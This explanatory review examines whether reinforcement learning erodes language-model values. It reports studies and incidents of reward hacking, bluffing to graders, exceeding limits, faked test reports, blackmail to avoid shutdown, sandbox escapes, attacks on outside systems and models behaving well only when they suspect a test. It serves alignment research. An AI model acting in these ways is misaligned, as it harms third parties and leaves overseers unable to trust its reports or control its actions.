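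On this view, the effect of reinforcement on values depends on which behavior is rewarded, so the same amount of it could help or harm them. Rewarding an honest bug fix is evidence that the Assistant is honest, so it could restore values that reinforcement erodes according to the dilution argument. Rewarding cheating could do damage well beyond the task, even if it were a tiny share of training.

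Studies of models' internal activity give this some support. *The persona selection model* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found an activity pattern in GPT-4o that controlled whether narrow training on bad examples made the model broadly malicious. The same pattern was active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found that the direction of activity associated with the Assistant already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

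However, post-training may do more than choose among characters. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that learns which character to use and when. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, the router could switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim. Reinforcement would then have added a new goal without changing any of the inherited characters.

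Post-training also seems to affect more than the Assistant's own replies. In one experiment, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, it would help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced a prediction that should have been neutral. In this case that is reassuring about the Assistant's character, but it casts some doubt on the idea that the original predictor survives unchanged.

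Marks and colleagues say their persona model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year. They base this on their impression from working with Claude and accept that it could change. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona view is roughly true but argues that it will fail under heavy reinforcement. No pretraining text comes from a real superintelligence, so the language model would have to extrapolate how a kind character would behave with concepts no person has had. The essay expresses doubt that rewards for programming and mathematics would lead the model to the values people would reach by growing wiser in their own way.

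A commenter on the essay replies that traits from earlier training would mostly persist as the model became more capable, so it would never suddenly discover that it was superintelligent and have to guess what to value. The commenter worries more about a character that had only ever pretended to be good and stopped pretending once it had enough power. If that is right, the priority is to instill good character before the heaviest reinforcement begins.

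### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The extreme case of dilution is a system trained on no human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of skilled human Go players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a later program, started from random weights and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through self-play alone. Marks and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's goal-directed behaviour can't have come from human characters, because it never learned any.

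AlphaZero is good evidence that reinforcement can produce great competence without imitation, at least where a computer can simulate the task perfectly and score it exactly. Removing the human contribution to training would therefore not always make a system less capable, and competition might give developers little reason to preserve that contribution.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about values. A record of Go moves contains almost no information about how the players treated other people, so AlphaGo had few human values to lose. Winning was also exactly what the designers wanted, and the rules of Go gave the program no way to lie or steal. Byrnes himself does not object to ruthless chess programs.

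### Bing's Sydney

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot codenamed Sydney to its Bing search engine, and it became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post in which a user in India reported that Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed", though Fortune could not confirm the exchange was authentic. In a support thread quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the chatbot called a user "desperate or delusional" and wrote that its creator was on a secret mission to save the world.

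Byrnes uses Sydney as an example of misbehaviour from pure imitation. He writes that it went through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning without any reinforcement, and that its craziness had "a very human flavor", unlike the ruthless pursuit of goals in some later models.

His source is a forum comment that pieces together public statements, and it supports a slightly weaker claim. Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. One of its managers described in detail how the company fine-tuned the model and classified harmful conversations, but did not mention RLHF. In March 2023 another manager, Mikhail Parakhin, described an update that included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which suggests that earlier versions may have had no RLHF. An article in Communications of the ACM offered a rival guess, that Microsoft had tried without success to add an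 existing RLHF model to a newer language model. The evidence favours little or no reinforcement, but it doesn't establish that there was none.

The exchange from India is even less certain evidence, because it may not have come from the system that alarmed users in 2023. Microsoft told reporters that its tests in India began in late 2020 with earlier models.

Parakhin's explanation of what went wrong fits imitation well. If users kept writing rude or strange messages, the model lost track of who had written what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying. It continued a hostile conversation with more hostility, as human text often does. Sydney therefore supports the premise that imitation produces human dispositions, but only if these include the dispositions of people arguing furiously online. It also suggests that the right kind of reinforcement can help, since RLHF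 selects against such outbursts and a larger share of it would probably have made Sydney nicer.

### The closed box

In the discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity was in a similar position between 30,000 BC and today, and it invented writing, science and industry without training data from outside. Byrnes asks what would have to happen inside the box for the models to make comparable progress.

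Byrnes argues that the models would have to keep changing their weights, because whole new fields of knowledge would be too much to handle as text in a prompt. Something would also have to select which new ideas to keep. If the models trained on whatever they rated as correct, their mistakes would accumulate, so he thinks the selection would have to depend on results. If each century of such learning replaced a tenth of whatever determines the models' behaviour, 0.5 per cent of the original human influence would remain after 50 centuries.

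A reader proposed including character training throughout the model's later learning. If a fifth of each century's new learning were character training, and it worked, its share of the influence on behaviour would settle at about 20 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Byrnes replies that character training works because the model has learned from human text that people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who made that promise in the training text had then lied, training a model to make the promise would produce a model that lies. The further the weights move from their pretrained values, the less developers can rely on such associations.

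Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of an early model as a judge. Byrnes thinks strong optimisation would produce models that fool the judge, while weak optimisation would eventually fail to stop the models from drifting. The reader still thought it more than 50 per cent likely that good character would survive, partly because people often strengthen their values by interpreting new experiences in light of them, and an AI might do the same.

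Another reader asked why imitation couldn't extend to invention, since a perfect imitator of people would also invent writing. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to invent a new field. He therefore expects superintelligence to come either from a different kind of AI or from language models modified to rely on consequentialism, and to be ruthless by default either way. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, including the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Byrnes says mathematicians could understand that solution with concepts they already had, but such results make it riskier to assume a fixed limit on what models trained by imitation and some reinforcement can discover.

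The box is most useful as a test of whether anything restores inherited values when no new human text arrives. Real developers are in a better position, because they can add human writing, inspect the models and stop training. Humanity's own time in the box is also some evidence against the argument, since people spent those millennia selecting ideas by their results and did not all become ruthless.

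### Lifelong reinforcement in people

Reward shapes people throughout their lives, and most of them stay reasonably decent. This could mean that reinforcement doesn't harm values and may even help form them. People who cheat lose friends and jobs, so a lifetime of consequences could make honesty a habit. A model might develop the same habit if its training usually rewarded honesty.

Byrnes thinks this reading treats a common situation as universal. If cooperation is in someone's selfish interest 95 per cent of the time, that gives them no selfish reason to cooperate in the other 5 per cent. The objection is strongest for a learner that can tell the two kinds of situation apart. One that can't may do best by cooperating everywhere, and may keep the habit even when nobody is watching. An AI would have less reason to cooperate everywhere as it got better at recognising the exceptions.

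The other reading is that human reward includes social drives that current training rewards lack. Suppose the girl who owned up to breaking the plate grows up to sell used cars on commission. She earns more by hiding a car's faults. But she feels bad when she pictures a family stranded on the motorway, and worse when she imagines what her grandmother would think. On Byrnes's account, those feelings are part of her reward too, so years of reinforcement need not make her ruthless. A model trained only to close sales would get only the equivalent of the commission. A human rater would penalise the lies they noticed, but the saleswoman also feels uneasy about lies that nobody will discover.

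Byrnes therefore wants to design rewards that depend on what a system is thinking as well as what it visibly does. He guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but says nobody yet knows how to write that code for an AI.

The second reading explains more because it can account for honesty that brings no practical advantage, although the evidence for the drives Byrnes proposes is thin. If people can receive reinforcement all their lives without losing their values, the amount of reinforcement can't be harmful in itself. On this reading, the dilution argument applies only to reinforcement that rewards success and contains nothing like a social drive. A developer who found a working substitute for those drives could increase the share of reinforcement without the same risk.

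## Experiments on values before and after reinforcement learning

If the dilution argument is right, a model should behave less decently after heavy reinforcement for succeeding at tasks. The cleanest test compares copies of the same model with and without that reinforcement. Adding copies that received different amounts makes the test better, because it could show whether more reinforcement does more harm. Comparing two released models is a much weaker test, because they usually also differ in pretraining text, size and character training.

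### Rewards that pay for breaking rules

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used reinforcement to train a model with 4 billion weights on simulated office and software tasks. The instructions stated every rule, and the model could always finish the job without breaking any. But breaking a rule could earn more reward than any strategy that followed the rules. In one task, the model completed computing jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and the instructions limited the number of requests. Requests beyond the limit got more work done, and the reward depended only on the work.

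The model profitably exceeded its request limit in 12.5 per cent of 48 attempts before training and in 70.8 per cent afterwards. It also became better at the job, completing almost all the work when allowed more requests, up from 83 per cent. In a second task, the model had to repair software and publish a test report. Profitable violations rose from 1 attempt in 48 to all 48, and the reported scores went up while the actual repairs got worse.

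Shen also varied the share of training tasks on which cheating was rewarded. With the same amount of training, the model exceeded the request limit and benefited from it in 81.3 per cent of attempts when all the tasks were exploitable, but in only 18.8 per cent when a quarter were. A longer run of 128 updates with the one-quarter mixture raised the figure to 97.9 per cent, though only about 500 of its 2,048 rollouts were attempts at exploitable tasks. A lower share of exploitable tasks therefore delayed the habit but did not prevent it, and the amount of reinforcement needed was very small by commercial standards.

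This is the closest we have so far to a dose experiment, and it supports the claim that reinforcement can weaken a model's tendency to follow rules. But Shen generally compared one trained model per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. Exceeding a request limit is also much less serious than cruelty or treachery.

Small changes in the reward can determine whether reinforcement makes a model more honest or less. A test can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A model that reviews code can therefore call a program buggy and give an input on which it fails, or call it correct, which no test can confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, paid a reward b for every verdict of "correct" and a reward r for every "buggy" verdict with a valid counterexample. If the program is in fact buggy, "correct" is a bluff that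 always pays. If p is the chance that the model's counterexample works, honesty should survive, to a first approximation, when

p × r > b

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. One of their code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement. If r is 1, an honest attempt by that model is worth p × r = 0.735 on average, so it should lose to a bluff worth b = 0.8 and beat one worth 0.7. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with p × r above b, although in some runs just above that threshold the model first shifted towards bluffing, almost completely in the case of code.

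Below the threshold, honesty could still survive if the model improved quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that both gave the same average reward at the start. On logic puzzles with p × r at 95 per cent of b, all four models trained with the checker became less honest, then recovered as their proofs improved and honesty brought more reward. They ended up giving the honest verdict on 68 to 85 per cent of the relevant puzzles. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

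These eight runs started from the same model and lasted equally long, so the amount of reinforcement can't explain why only half of them produced honest models. Raising the reward for the honest verdict also has risks. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of all *correct* programs buggy.

Whether a rare cheat spreads also depends on how many tasks it works on. In theory, reinforcement with a KL penalty preserves the starting ratio between honest successes and equally rewarded cheats. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied reinforcement without the penalty, in a model of about 100,000 weights that answered the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, as if "47" were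 always accepted.

At the start, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. Reinforcement reduced this to 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When a single wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16 per cent on average, with individual runs between 2 and 56 per cent, and a larger training step raised it by 60 percentage points. Because all the problems share the same weights, training on a problem where "47" is rejected makes the model less likely to give that answer on the others, and training on one where it is accepted makes the model more likely to give it. Rewriting the tests works on almost any coding task that allows it, so this toy model suggests that this kind of cheat will spread.

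### Effects outside the rewarded tasks

Training on resource limits made a model somewhat worse at following other rules, but not consistently. Shen gave this model, which overran request limits, a different job in which it had to get fresh evidence and approval before releasing its work. It followed all the rules in 53 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for the untrained model. In a harder version that combined these rules with changing permissions, the two models did about equally well.

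The best-known evidence of wider damage is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in Anthropic's study, models that discovered reward hacks during reinforcement on the company's own coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The second paper also found some of the same effect outside production training. In both studies the damage followed from learning to cheat, so neither shows that reinforcement in general is harmful.

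Anthropic reported a related comparison in September 2026. Its researchers built a simplified simulation of a real incident in which AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They gave each model a puzzle with no honest solution and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38 per cent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 had presumably also received plenty of reinforcement, so the difference is better evidence about the effect of rewarding cheating than about the effect of the amount of reinforcement.

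### Values that persist

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested moral judgement in four base models with 7 to 70 billion weights, before any reinforcement learning. One item paired "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" with the claim that this was clearly wrong. The researchers searched for the set of true-or-false labels that was most consistent according to the model itself, without supplying human answers. On a collection of everyday moral judgements, these labels were right at least 81 per cent of the time, which was better than the chat versions of the same models did when asked directly.

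Much of a chat model's moral knowledge is therefore present before any reinforcement. But a model that can label a lie as wrong may still tell one. The chat models' lower scores aren't evidence that this knowledge eroded, because the methods of questioning differed.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models with 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and a second language model classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When a 3-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on a different dataset made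 its answers more supportive of immigration.

Later training on human preferences usually had much less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns the values set by fine-tuning. That seems slightly too strong for the one method they tested in which the model generates new answers and a reward model scores them. This method raised support for action on climate change by 20 points, more than some of the shifts from fine-tuning. They also found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so training on them gives a model little reason to favour one set of values over another. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training did change the model's stances. Their result therefore depends on which answers were rewarded. It also concerns stated opinions on topics such as immigration,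 which are weak evidence of whether a model will cheat.

Another inherited trait is the ability to stay in character, which matters if a model's values belong to a persona. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model equal training budgets on school mathematics. Reinforcement lowered the model's score for consistency in role-play slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 2.53. The fine-tuned model also got worse at mathematics, so its larger drop may simply reflect poor training. When the researchers added random personas, such as a carpenter, to the prompts during reinforcement, the score rose to 3.41, so rewarding correct answers didn't have to weaken the model's ability to stay in character.

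Anthropic has studied whether good dispositions survive reinforcement in larger models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, rather than to faulty rewards. On this account, when the model was given an unfamiliar role with tools and a goal, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scene like a dramatic story about an AI. The tendency to blackmail would then have come from pretraining, and reinforcement had failed to remove it.

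Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. To test whether such gains would last, they prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The three kept their initial advantage, and behaviour improved further during the run.

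That is good evidence that values persist when reinforcement pushes in the same direction as the earlier training, as it did here by rewarding harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

They also found that alignment training can generalise poorly. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptation lowered misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained why the AI resisted lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised *users* on ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour in a broader audit. If this holds more widely, values taught with reasons may be more likely to persist in new kinds of task, but nobody has yet tested whether they withstand rewards for cheating.

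### Preventing and repairing the damage

In Shen's simulation, subtracting 1 from the reward for any attempt that broke a rule prevented most of the harm. A model trained with this penalty from the start never profitably exceeded the request limit in 48 attempts, and it did slightly more work within the limit than the untrained model. It also followed the rules in 89 per cent of attempts at the unfamiliar release job. The penalty was less effective on models that had already learned to exceed the limit. Those trained further with the penalty still exceeded it in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for those trained further without it. The simulator also detected every violation, which developers can't count on in real work.

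Bottman and Oblomkov found that the order of rewards affects how honest a model remains. They first trained a model under a high reward for honest proofs, then cut the reward to a level at which bluffing would normally prevail. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67 per cent. When they used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended no higher than 47 per cent. In one set of models whose honesty had collapsed, they could still read the right answer from the internal activity, so training had changed the models' reports more than the information they held.

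A third approach mixes imitation into the reward. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell a model's answers from example answers. Their method, VARL, multiplies the usual reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer is one of the examples. Suppose a model can pass a coding task's tests either by fixing the bug or by rewriting the test file. If the discriminator gives the fix a probability of 0.6 and the rewritten file 0.02, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.02 instead of 1 each.

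Damani and colleagues tested VARL on number puzzles that the model could pass by editing the test file. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in more than 96 per cent of answers, with or without a weak KL penalty. With VARL, the rate was 1 per cent, and the share of puzzles the model solved without cheating rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating began to spread early in the VARL run, but they think the discriminator then learned to recognise it as typical of the model, which removed the reward.

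Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so comparing them is a fair test of adding imitation to reinforcement. The comparison doesn't test human values, because another language model, o4-mini, wrote the puzzle examples. o4-mini cheated in a tenth of those examples, more often than the model did after training. In a separate bug-fixing experiment with human-written examples, VARL kept the model's edits small, as human edits usually are, while ordinary reinforcement led it to rewrite whole programs.

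### Evidence from deployed models

Commercial models have had far more reinforcement than these small ones, and some have done real damage. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told to find a secret in a practice network without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It blames their behaviour on recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it could be doing harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour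 hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

Byrnes would expect heavy reinforcement to make a model pursue a task at other people's expense, but we can't identify the cause from the incidents alone. Anthropic later tested eight models in simulations of such situations, including an exercise with no permitted solution and coding tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

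| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models are not the worst, which would count against the dilution argument if they had received the most reinforcement. But Anthropic has not disclosed how much each model received, and it has changed its training tasks and alignment training over time, so nobody outside the company can use these rates to estimate the effect of the amount of reinforcement. Anthropic suspects that learned reward hacking explains most of the differences in sandbox escapes, and credits the removal of exploitable tasks for some of the improvement, but it has not confirmed either explanation. Case studies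 of finished models can't be used to estimate the effect of the amount of reinforcement either. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes finished models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Snapshots from a single training run are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement to 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1's score was low throughout. In at least one large model, then, behaviour improved with more reinforcement. But the run included alignment training as well as task rewards, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so we can't tell from the snapshots what task rewards alone would have done.

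All such tests are weakened when models suspect that a situation is simulated. In every run of the simulated security exercise that ended in severe harm, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. Suppose two models both act harmfully in half of the runs they think are fake and in none of the others. If one suspects a simulation in 80 per cent of runs and the other in 20 per cent, their measured rates of harm will be 40 and 10 per cent, although they would behave identically in a situation they believed was real. Anthropic found that the newer models suspected a simulation less often but also caused severe harm less often when they did suspect one, so reduced suspicion could explain only part of their improvement.

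Reinforcement learning can also make a model look better aligned than it is. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model might behave impeccably whenever it detects signs of an alignment test, and more reinforcement might make it better at recognising these tests.

### A dose-response experiment

No experiment so far has varied the amount of ordinary task reinforcement and then tested a model's values far from its training tasks.

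| Evidence | Same starting model? | Amount of reinforcement varied? | Tested away from the training tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Yes | Yes, in small doses | On other workplace rules |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Yes | Mainly the payoff varied | No |
| Anthropic's hack-trained Opus 4.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Yes | Followed during training | On stated opinions |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | No | On role-play |
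| Kutasov and colleagues | No, four versions with the same reinforcement | Followed during training | Yes |
| Damani and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's released models | No | Undisclosed | Yes |

Researchers could fill the gap by giving one base model brief supervised fine-tuning, so that it can follow instructions, and then making many copies. Each copy would get 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. Half of the copies that got reinforcement learning would train on coding and mathematics tasks that the researchers had checked closely for flaws. The rest would train on the same tasks, but with a quarter of them altered so that cheating earned reward. Neither group would get character training, and the researchers would repeat every run several times.

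They would then test the copies in situations unrelated to code or mathematics. The tests would check whether the model admits a mistake that the user hasn't noticed, flatters someone who is about to make a bad investment, or passes on a secret to help it finish an errand. If reinforcement for success erodes values in itself, behaviour should get worse as the dose increases, even in the group with sound tasks. If the effect depends on what is rewarded, only the group with flawed tasks should get worse. If there is a threshold, behaviour should stay about the same over a wide range of doses and then get worse.

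The researchers would need roughly 1,100 test conversations per copy to have a good chance of detecting a rise in lying from 2 to 4 per cent. Most of Shen's figures are based on 48 attempts. The researchers should also record how often each copy suspects it is being tested, since that could change with the dose too. To separate the effect of reward from that of practising the tasks, they could train a further set of copies to imitate their own successful attempts for the same number of updates.

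Skill is harder to control for. A copy with more reinforcement will probably be better at planning, and it might lie more successfully without being any more willing to lie. Some tests should therefore be easy enough that every copy could deceive the user if it tried.

The experiment would also need to include a very large amount of reinforcement learning. If a model's values don't change until reinforcement learning has used about as much computation as pretraining, an experiment that stops at 1 per cent of that amount will miss the change. Researchers can afford to match the computation used in pretraining for a model with a billion weights, but a model that small may have few stable values to lose.
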